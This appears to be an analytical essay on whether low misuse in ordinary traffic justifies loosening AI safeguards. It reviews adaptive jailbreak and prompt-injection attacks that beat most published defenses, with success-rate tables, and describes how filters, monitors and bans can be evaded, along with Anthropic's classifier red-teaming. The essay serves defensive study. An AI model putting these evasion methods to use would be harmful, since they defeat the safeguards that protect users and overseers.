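# Ordinary Traffic and Adaptive Attackers as Evidence for Relaxing AI Defenses

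## What ordinary traffic and adaptive attacks each measure

Companies that offer AI models to the public use safeguards, or defenses, to stop or detect misuse, such as getting a model's help with a cyberattack, a fraud or a biological weapon. These defenses range from training a model to refuse certain requests to banning abusive accounts. They also get in the way of honest customers, so companies come under pressure to loosen them, and the pressure grows when misuse seems rare. Whether a low rate of misuse in everyday use is a good reason to loosen a defense depends on what that rate measures.

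The American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that produced many false positives, meaning harmless requests that were blocked. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to a weaker model. After an outcry over the model's restrictions on AI development work, the company told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined its filters against new threats. If the people in charge of such a filter looked back over a few months of use and found almost no misuse and many complaints, they would probably want to loosen it.

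A company cannot get proof that relaxing a defense is safe. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) points out that an observed failure can show that a computer system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. A less familiar part of the argument is that nobody can show that a particular measure is unnecessary either, because a period without attacks doesn't rule out one tomorrow. The response to new information can therefore only be to "ratchet upward", as Herley put it. A company that demanded proof before relaxing any defense would never relax one, and its users would live with the drawbacks of every defense permanently. It has to work from estimates instead, so it needs to know which quantity each piece of evidence helps estimate.

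### The layers on a deployed model

A filter is one layer among several. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a fairly typical set. A usage policy states what customers may do. Training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and staff and outside experts test it before release. After release, misuse classifiers (smaller AI systems that read requests or answers) block what they judge harmful in real time. The company warns or closes accounts that keep breaking the rules. Its staff also look for patterns across many conversations, because some misuse shows up only in aggregate. Because detection is incomplete, they also watch hacker forums and social media for signs of abuse that the automated systems might have missed.

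*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that adds other layers. It checks customers' identities, so that a banned person cannot easily come back under a new name, and pays rewards for reported jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful requests, so it is far more useful to an attacker than one that unlocks a single answer.

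Classifiers block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones, and a company can choose which error it would rather make. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. For Fable 5 it made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. In a later post, Anthropic said that the margin includes many benign uses it would prefer to allow, and that it can adjust the margin's size. A company can loosen a filter by narrowing the margin or by training a more accurate classifier, as Anthropic set out to do in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A more accurate classifier can in principle block fewer honest users without letting more harmful requests through. Customers see fewer blocks in either case, so the two changes look the same to them.

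### Three kinds of evidence

Ordinary traffic consists of the requests that a deployed system receives from its everyday users. A company can use it to learn how much misuse its monitors catch among current users with current safeguards in place. It is also the best place to count false positives, because no test set reproduces the odd mix of things people ask.

A static test runs a fixed set of attacks, collected without regard to the defense under test, and shows whether the defense stops them. Such tests are inexpensive, repeatable and useful for catching regressions between versions, but they are a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gave a range of systems hazardous prompts, first plainly and then combined with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. But three of the systems (Gemma 4 31B Instruct,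 DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. A real attacker would abandon a jailbreak that works less well than simply asking, so the score under attack understates what even a lazy attacker would get from those three systems.

An adaptive attacker learns how a defense responds and changes the attack accordingly. Tests with such attackers give an idea of how often a determined person would get through and how much effort it would take. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that only this kind of test can support a claim of robustness. Its adaptive attacks got past most of the 12 published defenses tested more than 90% of the time, although the majority had first reported attack success rates near zero. According to the paper, part of the problem is that developers keep reusing old collections of jailbreaks that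 worked on earlier models. Blocking those jailbreaks is little evidence that a defense would stop other attacks.

The gap between the two kinds of test is clearest when one team runs both on the same models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that the answer was harmful. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 faced both fixed templates and adaptive attacks, but Claude Fable 5.1 did not face the templates. Fixed templates succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. An automated search that revised its prompts based on the model's replies succeeded in 8.52% and 5.02%, respectively.

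On those figures, the adaptive attack did about fifty times better against Opus 4.8 and more than a hundred times better against Fable 5. Some of that gap comes from how attempts were counted. Franco tried six templates on every request and counted each as an attempt, but counted a whole adaptive search as one. The templates produced 80 successes against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5, so they succeeded on at most 1.0% and 0.2% of requests, even if every success was on a different request. Counted per request, the adaptive search did at least eight times better against Opus 4.8 and at least twenty times better against Fable 5. That is still a large difference, and a company that had run only the templates would have missed it. But an attack success rate means little without knowing whether it is per attempt, per attacker or per target.

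Results from adaptive tests also need careful interpretation. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measured the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. Its testers found many against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is consistent with Franco's 5.02%, because Franco counted any single harmful request on which the search got through, whereas the leaderboard's testers wanted one technique that would work reliably on most requests. Where they found none, the leaderboard gives only a lower bound on the cost. A systematic attacker using the same methods would probably have to spend at least that much, and perhaps a great deal more, though a cleverer method might cost less.

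Neither kind of test measures how many people will attack, because the testers arrange for the attackers to take part.

### Splitting the misuse rate into its parts

It helps to write the thing down. For a given defense *d*,

successful misuse = *N* × *a*(*d*) × *s*(*d*)

where *N* is the number of people who would misuse the system if nothing guarded it, *a*(*d*) is the share of them who try, given the defense, and *s*(*d*) is the share of those who succeed, given the defense. The company does not observe even this product directly, since its monitors catch only some of the cases:

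recorded misuse = successful misuse × *r*(*d*)

where *r*(*d*) is the share that the company detects. Static and adaptive tests bear on *s*. A count of misuse in ordinary traffic is a reading of the whole product, under the defense in force at the time.

For example, a hypothetical system has 10 million users, 1,000 of whom would misuse it if it had no filter. The filter deters 950 of them, who have heard that the system is strict or who gave up after trying once elsewhere. The other 50 try, and the filter stops 90% of them, so 5 succeed. That is one successful misuser for every two million users, a rate most people would find reassuring.

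If the company removes the filter and all 1,000 would-be misusers come back and succeed, there will be 1,000 successes, 200 times the present number. An analyst who holds the number of attempts fixed at 50 would add the 45 that the filter now stops to the 5 that succeed, and forecast only 50 successes. Among 10 million users, that might seem acceptable in exchange for ending the complaints. In this case the forecast would be too low by a factor of 20, because it leaves out deterrence and only one in twenty would-be misusers was trying while the filter was in place.

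The traffic could not have warned the analyst. Very different situations produce the same five successes:

| Would misuse an unguarded system | Share who try now | Share of those who succeed now | Successes now | Successes without the filter, if all try and succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 5 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 100% | 10% | 5 | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 5 | 5 |

The filter prevents no misuse in the bottom row, and the people complaining about it are right, but in the top row it prevents nearly all the misuse that would otherwise occur. This is the prevention paradox, in which a working defense looks unnecessary because it keeps harm low.

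Besides counting successes, a company can look at what its filter blocked. In the first two rows it would find 45 people whom the filter stopped, and in the bottom row none, so it could use the log to detect a useless filter. It could not use the log to tell the top row from the middle one, because the 950 people who never tried left no entry. Even finding the 45 may be hard. If the filter also wrongly blocks one user in a thousand, they would be mixed in with about 10,000 people who were doing nothing wrong.

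Incomplete detection makes the problem worse. If five misuses succeed and the monitors catch 20% of them, the company records only one. The detection rate *r* may also change with the defense, because in many systems the filter that blocks a request also logs it, so removing the filter makes some misuse harder to detect. If detection fell from 20% to 2% while successes rose from 5 to 50, the company would still record one case.

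Real decisions seldom involve removing a filter entirely, but the same arithmetic applies to smaller changes. Suppose the company narrows its safety margin and the filter now stops 80% of those who try. With 50 people trying, successes double to 10. If word spreads and 200 try, 40 succeed. The figure of 1,000 for full removal is also an upper limit rather than a forecast, because other layers would still be in place, some people would fail for other reasons, and the number who came back would depend on what an attack requires and what they could gain from it.

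Clymer and colleagues offer a more careful version of the same accounting. In their model, annual risk is the expected number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage that a successful attempt does. An attempt counts only if a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The chance of success rises with the time the novice puts in, and safeguards lower it by using up some of that time. A novice who needs a certain number of answers from the model must also spend hours getting around the safeguards, and some will give up before they get those answers. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model to find the uplift, which is the risk the model adds beyond the other tools available.

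So the model does allow for people who give up, but it assumes a fixed number of attempts a year. When Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, they assume that the jailbreak "does not change the rate or spacing of attempts". In their example run, the developer then has three months before risk crosses the acceptable threshold, but it would have less time if news of the jailbreak drew in new people. They say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. Here the conservative choice would be to use *N*, the number of people who would try an unguarded model, which cannot be measured from traffic on a guarded one. Clymer and colleagues rely on experts on the threat in question to judge the number of attempts, rather than on a measurement, which is probably the best anyone can do.

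### Why past behavior may not survive a change of policy

Economists have also faced this problem. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticized how governments used statistical models of the economy. Because the models forecast the next few quarters well, officials trusted them to predict the effects of new policies. In particular, officials used them to estimate how much they could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation, since past data showed the two moving in opposite directions.

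Lucas's objection was that people had produced those data while expecting the old policy to continue. In his account, sellers who see their own prices go up cannot tell at once whether demand for their goods has risen or whether all prices are rising together. They guess that it is partly the former, and they produce more. Stripped down, his equation is

output = normal output + *k* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

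where *k* is a positive number. Say that people expect inflation of 2%. In years when it turns out to be 4%, output is above normal, and a statistician looking back over the period finds a dependable trade-off. But let the government aim for 4% every year, and people come to expect 4%. The bracket goes to zero and the extra output disappears. Nothing was wrong with the old data. They described how people behave when inflation surprises them, and the new policy did away with the surprise. Lucas concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models", and that a model's success at short-term forecasting is no evidence about what it predicts for a different policy. He did not claim the idea as his own, and credited Frank Knight, John Muth and Milton Friedman with most of it.

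A filter is a policy in this sense, and the share of people who try to get past it is a response to that policy. As long as the filter stays the same, a company may be able to predict next month's misuse very accurately from this month's. That accuracy doesn't help predict misuse after the filter changes, because *a*(*d*) described people facing the old filter.

Lucas also rejected the hope that people change their habits slowly enough for officials to rely on the old relationships for a few quarters without much risk, calling it "both false and misleading". Some policy changes shift behavior at once (his example was a temporary tax surcharge), and when behavior shifts slowly, the eventual harm still has to be counted. For a company that loosens a filter, a quiet first month may mean that few people want to misuse the system, or that few of them have noticed the change yet.

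The critique does not predict that attempts will rise by a large or specific amount, only that the amount cannot be estimated from the old data. Keynesian economists who looked for such shifts in behavior questioned how much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s those shifts explained. Lucas himself thought economists could forecast the effects of a policy change if they modeled how people's decisions depend on the policy and if the people affected understood the new rule. For a safeguard, this requires evidence about how attackers respond when a defense changes, which is harder to get than traffic counts or test scores.

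### A safer model and a well-guarded one

Misuse of a model may be rare because the model could not help a criminal much anyway, or because it is highly capable of helping but has good safeguards. Ordinary traffic can look identical in both cases, and calling both models "safe" blurs the difference. Removing the filter changes very little for the incapable model but could change a great deal for the capable one. Clymer and colleagues distinguish the two cases by assessing a "pre-mitigation" assistant, which answers everything, separately from the "post-mitigation" one that the public gets.

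Fable 5 is a clear example. Anthropic released it on the same day as Claude Mythos 5, and the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The company describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and says that Fable 5 gives attackers no such capability. Since the underlying model is the same, the difference comes from the safeguards. A low rate of cyber misuse on Fable 5 would therefore be evidence about its safeguards and the people who encounter them, but hardly any evidence about what would happen if Anthropic removed the safeguards.

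Test scores can also mix up the two. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic has said that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". In Franco's comparison, the adaptive search succeeded less often against Fable 5 (5.02%) than against Opus 4.8 (8.52%). But Fable 5 replied to only 56.1% of the attempts, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0%. On the prompts that each model did answer, the search succeeded at nearly the same rate, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8, so most of Fable 5's lead came from declining more often. Declining is a good way to be safe, but users complain about it, and a company that made its model decline less often could not count on keeping the lead.

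## Twelve published defenses retested by adaptive attackers

Researchers knew that attackers adapt to filters long before they had language models to protect. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and colleagues modeled the problem as a game, using spam as their example. A spam filter learns from old messages which words indicate spam, and spammers then change their words, so the filter's accuracy on last year's mail does not reliably predict its accuracy on next year's. In the game, the designer works out how a spammer would best evade the filter and builds the filter to counter that evasion.

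The same thing happened with image classifiers in the 2010s. Tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers published many defenses. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting such pictures in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that several newer defenses only hid the signal that standard attacks followed, and that an attacker who noticed this could work around it. By 2020 many designers were running adaptive attacks on their own defenses before publishing, but these attacks were often too weak. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen of those defenses with stronger ones in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

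Carlini and Tramèr also helped write *The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2026. The paper tests defenses for language models against adaptive attackers, as the earlier work did for image classifiers. Nasr and the 13 others who wrote it work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere.

### The defenses and their claims

Nasr and colleagues tested ten of the twelve defenses with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. They tested the other two with jailbreaks.

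Three of the defenses change only the prompt. Spotlighting transforms untrusted text so that the model can tell where the text came from, and *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) reported that this cut attack success from above 50% to below 2%. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Robust Prompt Optimization adds a suffix that its designers tuned against a simulated adversary. *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) reported attack success rates of 6% on GPT-4 and 0% on Llama 2.

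Three more defenses retrain the model. Circuit Breakers interrupts the model's internal processing when the model begins to produce something harmful, and *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) claimed that it works "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". StruQ (2024) puts the user's instructions and outside data in separate channels and trains the model to obey only the first. Meta-SecAlign trains a model to prefer the user's task over an injected one. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks succeed 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office and travel tasks.

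Four more of the defenses are separate filters that check text for attacks: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) says the second version of PromptGuard has "clear state of the art performance".

The remaining two defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. DataSentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request swapped for a neutral one. If the agent takes the same actions both times, it is probably following instructions that didn't come from the user. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reported that its method detects both existing and adaptive attacks, and *MELON* (2025) reported better results on AgentDojo than the best earlier defenses.

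Some of these designers had therefore thought about adaptive attackers. Some of the attackers also knew the defenses well. Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the search attacks, had co-written StruQ.

### How the attackers worked

Each automated attack runs a loop in which a program proposes some text, sends it to the defended system, scores the result and writes new text based on the most promising attempts. The methods differ in how they write the new text. One uses the target model's gradients, which requires access to the model's internals. Nasr and colleagues used this method only against Robust Prompt Optimization. Another uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it for getting closer to the attack's goal. The third has Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite earlier attempts based on how they performed, with a limit of 800 queries for each target.

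They also ran an online contest for human attackers, with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants submitted a text, watched the agent respond, and tried again. The contestants didn't know that some of the challenges had a defense.

On AgentDojo, the researchers counted a scenario as a successful attack if the search found any text that worked within 800 queries. They also ran the benchmark's standard fixed attack for comparison. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B. The median number of queries covers only successful searches.

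| Defense | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
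| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and in every case the researchers tried against StruQ. The DataSentinel test instead required the attacker to evade the detector and make the model do a task the user hadn't requested. The model did this task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

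These numbers may also be inflated, because an automated attacker optimizes for a high score. In one run against StruQ, it learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing about the defense. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated judges of harmful answers can be exploited in similar ways. The risk is smaller on AgentDojo, because the benchmark checks whether the agent took the action the attacker wanted.

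GPT-5 Mini is the strongest case against relying on fixed tests. With no added defense, the fixed attack succeeded against it 0% of the time and the search 75% of the time. A company that had run only the fixed attack might have concluded that the model needed no filter, or that an existing filter could be removed.

Adaptation explains only part of the gap between the two columns. The fixed attack is a single template, while the search could try 800 texts. A fairer test would also give the fixed attacker a long list of templates. But in every row of the table, half of the successful searches needed fewer than 50 queries. Even against the fixed attack, Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly improved on having no defense. Spotlighting's original figure of below 2% came from tests on GPT models, so a low score on one static test may not carry over even to a different static test.

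PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether it would keep its advantage if someone tuned it to a false positive rate customers would accept.

The success rate of human attackers depends heavily on how it is counted. Contestants and the search attack both tried the same 29 scenarios. Together, the contestants succeeded on all of them, while the search succeeded on 69%. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. But the share of submissions that succeeded was often tiny. Against one version of GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, it was 0.2%, the same as without the defense.

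In some challenges, the share of attempts that succeeded was higher when a defense was present. With PromptGuard, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. The contest rewarded the shortest successful text, so people who had already won kept submitting new versions, and participants' skills varied a great deal. A success rate per attempt depends heavily on who makes the attempts and why they keep trying, as does the rate a company computes from its own traffic.

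### Why the fixed tests flattered the defenses

A static test uses attacks that are older than the defense, so the defense's designers can study them, train on them, and adjust the defense until it stops them. Even if nobody intends to cheat, the defense may end up recognizing features that the old attacks happened to share, and a new attack may not have those features.

Li and Liu (2024) showed in *InjecGuard* that some filters flag harmless text because it contains words common in prompt injections. To test rivals to their own filter, InjecGuard (now called PIGuard), they wrote 339 harmless sentences containing such words, including "ignore". Protect AI's detector and an earlier version of PromptGuard correctly passed fewer than 60% of them. Protect AI's detector flagged a question about whether one could ignore a warning in one's code. A filter like that will score well on a collection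 of attacks that use the word, but it will also flag programmers' harmless questions, and an attacker can avoid the word.

Retraining the model can produce similar shortcuts. SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, always put the simulated injection at the end of the data. Chen and colleagues found that the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent was often the user's own request. When a version of their model was trained this way, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded 0% of the time, partly because the model often did nothing at all. It completed only 15.5% of its ordinary tasks. Placing about half of the injections at the beginning raised task completion to 84.5% and attack success to 1.9%.

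Testing on attacks that the designers held back from training would expose some of these shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this for filters by leaving out whole datasets at a time from a collection of 18. But held-out attacks are still a fixed set. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), they test whether a defense generalizes across a declared range of attacks, whereas a fresh adaptive attack tests whether the defense has merely moved its weak points.

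Many of the successful attacks on the filters read like routine office notes, with nothing obviously hostile in them. Making a filter strict enough to block these attacks would cause a large rise in false positives, because it would also block a lot of real office notes.

There is some evidence that training can produce real robustness. Training worked for image classifiers when designers generated new attacks against the current model throughout the process, rather than using a fixed set. Even then, Nasr and colleagues say, the classifiers were robust only to the kinds of attack used in training.

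Research practice has changed since the paper came out. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation "a prerequisite for credible LLM-safety claims". Chen and colleagues now write that Meta-SecAlign "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks" and cite Nasr and colleagues among their reasons. They ran their own gradient-based attack on a different benchmark, and 47.1% of attacks succeeded against the 70B model. That is a substantial improvement on the 98.1% for the undefended model, but still far above 1.9%.

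Newer defenses have often already been tested adaptively. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports stable performance against several ready-made attack tools that adjust to a filter's feedback. This is better evidence than a fixed test, but its strength depends on how much effort went into the attacks, and these tools weren't built with SelfGrader in mind. The image-classifier researchers of 2020 had also tested their own defenses adaptively. Nasr and colleagues warn that even their own automated attacks should not become a target for designers to beat.

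### Were the attackers too strong?

Real attackers may have much less to work with. In the search attacks on filters, the attacker saw the filter's confidence score, which a sensible company would keep private. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of the paper describing each defense. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which someone who plants instructions on a web page usually can't see. Nobody's account was banned for failed attempts, either. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) note that attacks that send a classifier many similar queries "can easily result in account bans or query rejections" on a monitored system. If so, the figures above 90% may reflect a kind of attacker that most companies will never face.

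Part of the reply is a principle that Nasr and colleagues cite from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Secret designs leak, and most of these defenses weren't secret. Model Armor is proprietary, but anyone can read how the academic defenses work.

The results are a more persuasive reply. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defense, but it still succeeded 76% of the time with none. The contestants had no description of the defenses and still beat every challenge. The attacks also didn't take an enormous number of queries. An attacker who can't watch the victim's agent could buy the same product, plant text in their own inbox, and practice there.

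An unrealistic attack on Circuit Breakers was an early warning of a realistic one, which is a reason, though from only one case, not to dismiss attacks that look unrealistic. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) broke the defense 100% of the time by altering the numbers a model converts its input into. A customer of a hosted model can't do that, and Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not carry over to more realistic settings. A year later, Nasr and colleagues reached the same 100% with ordinary text.

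The objection therefore does little to support the claims that the defenses were robust. It is a much stronger reason not to read 90% as a forecast, because, as *EvalSafetyGap* points out, such results depend on the attacker's budget.

### What carries over to a deployed system

No one was operating the twelve defenses while Nasr and colleagues attacked them. A company running a deployed system can respond to an attack by closing the attacker's account, fixing the weakness, or adding the successful prompt to the filter's training data.

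A filter that an attacker can eventually break may still be useful in such a system, because it slows the attacker down. If a monitor has a 5% chance of catching and banning the attacker after each failed attempt, an attacker who needs 13 queries, the table's median with no defense, has a 54% chance of getting through before a ban. One who needs 46, the median with PIGuard, has about a 10% chance. So a company that removed the filter would also make its monitor much less effective.

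The arithmetic depends on a banned attacker staying banned and having nowhere else to practice. It also works better for jailbreaks than for prompt injection, which was the subject of ten of the twelve tests. A jailbreaker has an account to lose, but someone who hides instructions in a web page may have no account with the company. Bans also mainly hinder the search for a text that works. Once an attacker has found one, they can reuse it or pass it on until the company notices and patches it.

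Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any outside text, so their results don't show that every possible defense will fail. They excluded these designs because, in most of their scenarios, an injected instruction could not change such a plan and the attack would have been certain to fail. These designs suit only some tasks, but they don't depend on recognizing an attack.

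A filter that skilled attackers can beat may still be worth keeping. Nasr and colleagues call filters "useful—but limited", since they stop some unsophisticated attacks. Suppose 100 people each attack one of the AgentDojo scenarios, 95 with the fixed template and 5 with the full search. At the rates in the table, about 34 would succeed with no defense and about 4 with PIGuard. The filter prevents nearly nine-tenths of the successes, though it fails against most of the skilled attackers. Whether that is good enough depends on what the remaining 4 can do, and it probably is for spam but probably not for biological weapons.

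A near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test is a weak reason for a company to relax its other safeguards. If it loosens its account checks because its filter blocked every attack in a standard collection, it may weaken the layer that was stopping the more skilled attackers.

A log with no successful attacks can be misleading in a similar way. When the reinforcement-learning attacker first tried simple attacks against DataSentinel, the system refused them. Then the attacker found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that beat the defense. Until then, the log would have shown a long run of failures, and the defense would have seemed to be holding.

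## Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a family of filters that block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company has measured how much ordinary traffic they refuse. It has also paid for red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, and recorded how long a successful attack took.

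### Filters trained from a written list

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a "constitution", a written list of content the filter should allow and content it should block. The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's post announcing the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives a shorter example: recipes for mustard are allowed, but recipes for mustard gas are not.

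A language model with no training to refuse then writes many requests and answers that fit the entries on the list. The researchers translate these, reword them and restyle them as known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognize the same content in many forms. They also add harmless requests from contractors. They then train two classifiers on all of this, one that reads the user's request and one that reads the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway.

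Anthropic can change what the filter covers by editing the list, generating new examples and retraining. It can also loosen the filter without editing the list, by raising the score at which a classifier blocks. Sharma and colleagues chose that score by setting limits on false positives and finding the setting that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits, so the company's tolerance for complaints was part of the design from the start.

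### A strict prototype and a lenient successor

Sharma and colleagues first tested a strict prototype. They invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, which runs reward programs for finding security flaws, and about 183 actively took part. The attackers had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert would need reliable answers to many questions to build a weapon, and couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

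The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so it was of little use as a product. The researchers then built a more lenient version that covered only chemical weapons. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic says was not statistically significant. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

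The best of these numbers come from different versions of the filter. People attacked the strict prototype for thousands of hours, while the lenient version, which refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, had faced only automated tests. At the time of the paper, nobody had shown that a single filter could achieve both results. A company that loosens a filter after a good red-teaming result also lacks evidence that the new version withstands human attackers until it repeats the red-teaming.

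### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version of the classifiers that covered chemical weapons. The challenge ran from February 3 to 10, 2025, and had eight questions, each of which unlocked the next. The company counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work.

Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic judged to be borderline universal. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The four shared $55,000. The classifiers were the same on the sixth day as on the first, so the five days without a winner mostly showed that the attackers needed more time.

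The participants had two advantages that a real attacker would lack. An automated grader told them whether each answer had enough harmful detail, whereas someone making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live product, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and patched the weaknesses those users found.

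### The case for deployment in May 2025

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why the company considered its safeguards good enough for models that might significantly help people with a basic science background obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for the protections such models require. The report covers the classifiers and the safeguards that supplement them, including slower monitoring after the fact, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and vendors who watch black markets.

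Much of the evidence came from the public challenge. By Anthropic's estimate, the four people who finished each needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged 50. Even after they had seven answers, getting the eighth took at least three more hours. The answers also tended to be less detailed than an unguarded model's.

Anthropic acknowledged that these results might not carry over to the classifiers it was about to deploy, which were smaller and had a lower target for false positives. It tested the new classifiers on attacks that had worked against an early version of the system. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of these attacks, compared with 93.1% for the classifiers that had withstood the earlier red-teaming. This makes it less likely that the new classifiers were accidentally weaker, but the test used only a fixed set of attacks. Further red-teaming found several working jailbreaks, for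 which Anthropic said it had effective fixes.

The company did not claim that nobody would get through. It expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available for at most one day in every five to ten. Whether that is realistic depends on how often people find jailbreaks and how quickly Anthropic fixes them:

share of days exposed = *D* / (*D* + *G*)

where *D* is the number of days a public jailbreak keeps working and *G* is the number of days between a fix and the next public jailbreak. If a fix takes three days, *G* must be at least 12 to keep exposure to one day in five, and at least 27 to keep it to one in ten. Suppose the company then loosens the filter and people find jailbreaks twice as fast. If *G* falls from 27 days to 13.5, exposure rises from 10% to about 18%. The company would also receive fewer complaints, so the change might look like a success in ordinary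 traffic.

Anthropic had encouraging results with quick fixes. After it trained a classifier on variations of known attacks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation an hour or two, although deploying a new classifier could take days. The fix also raised the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

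All of this assumes that someone trying to make a weapon needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for a day or two is of limited use. Anthropic thought this was likely but wasn't sure. Someone might get a usable plan quickly and carry it out without further help, so even a brief jailbreak could be serious.

### The 2026 successor

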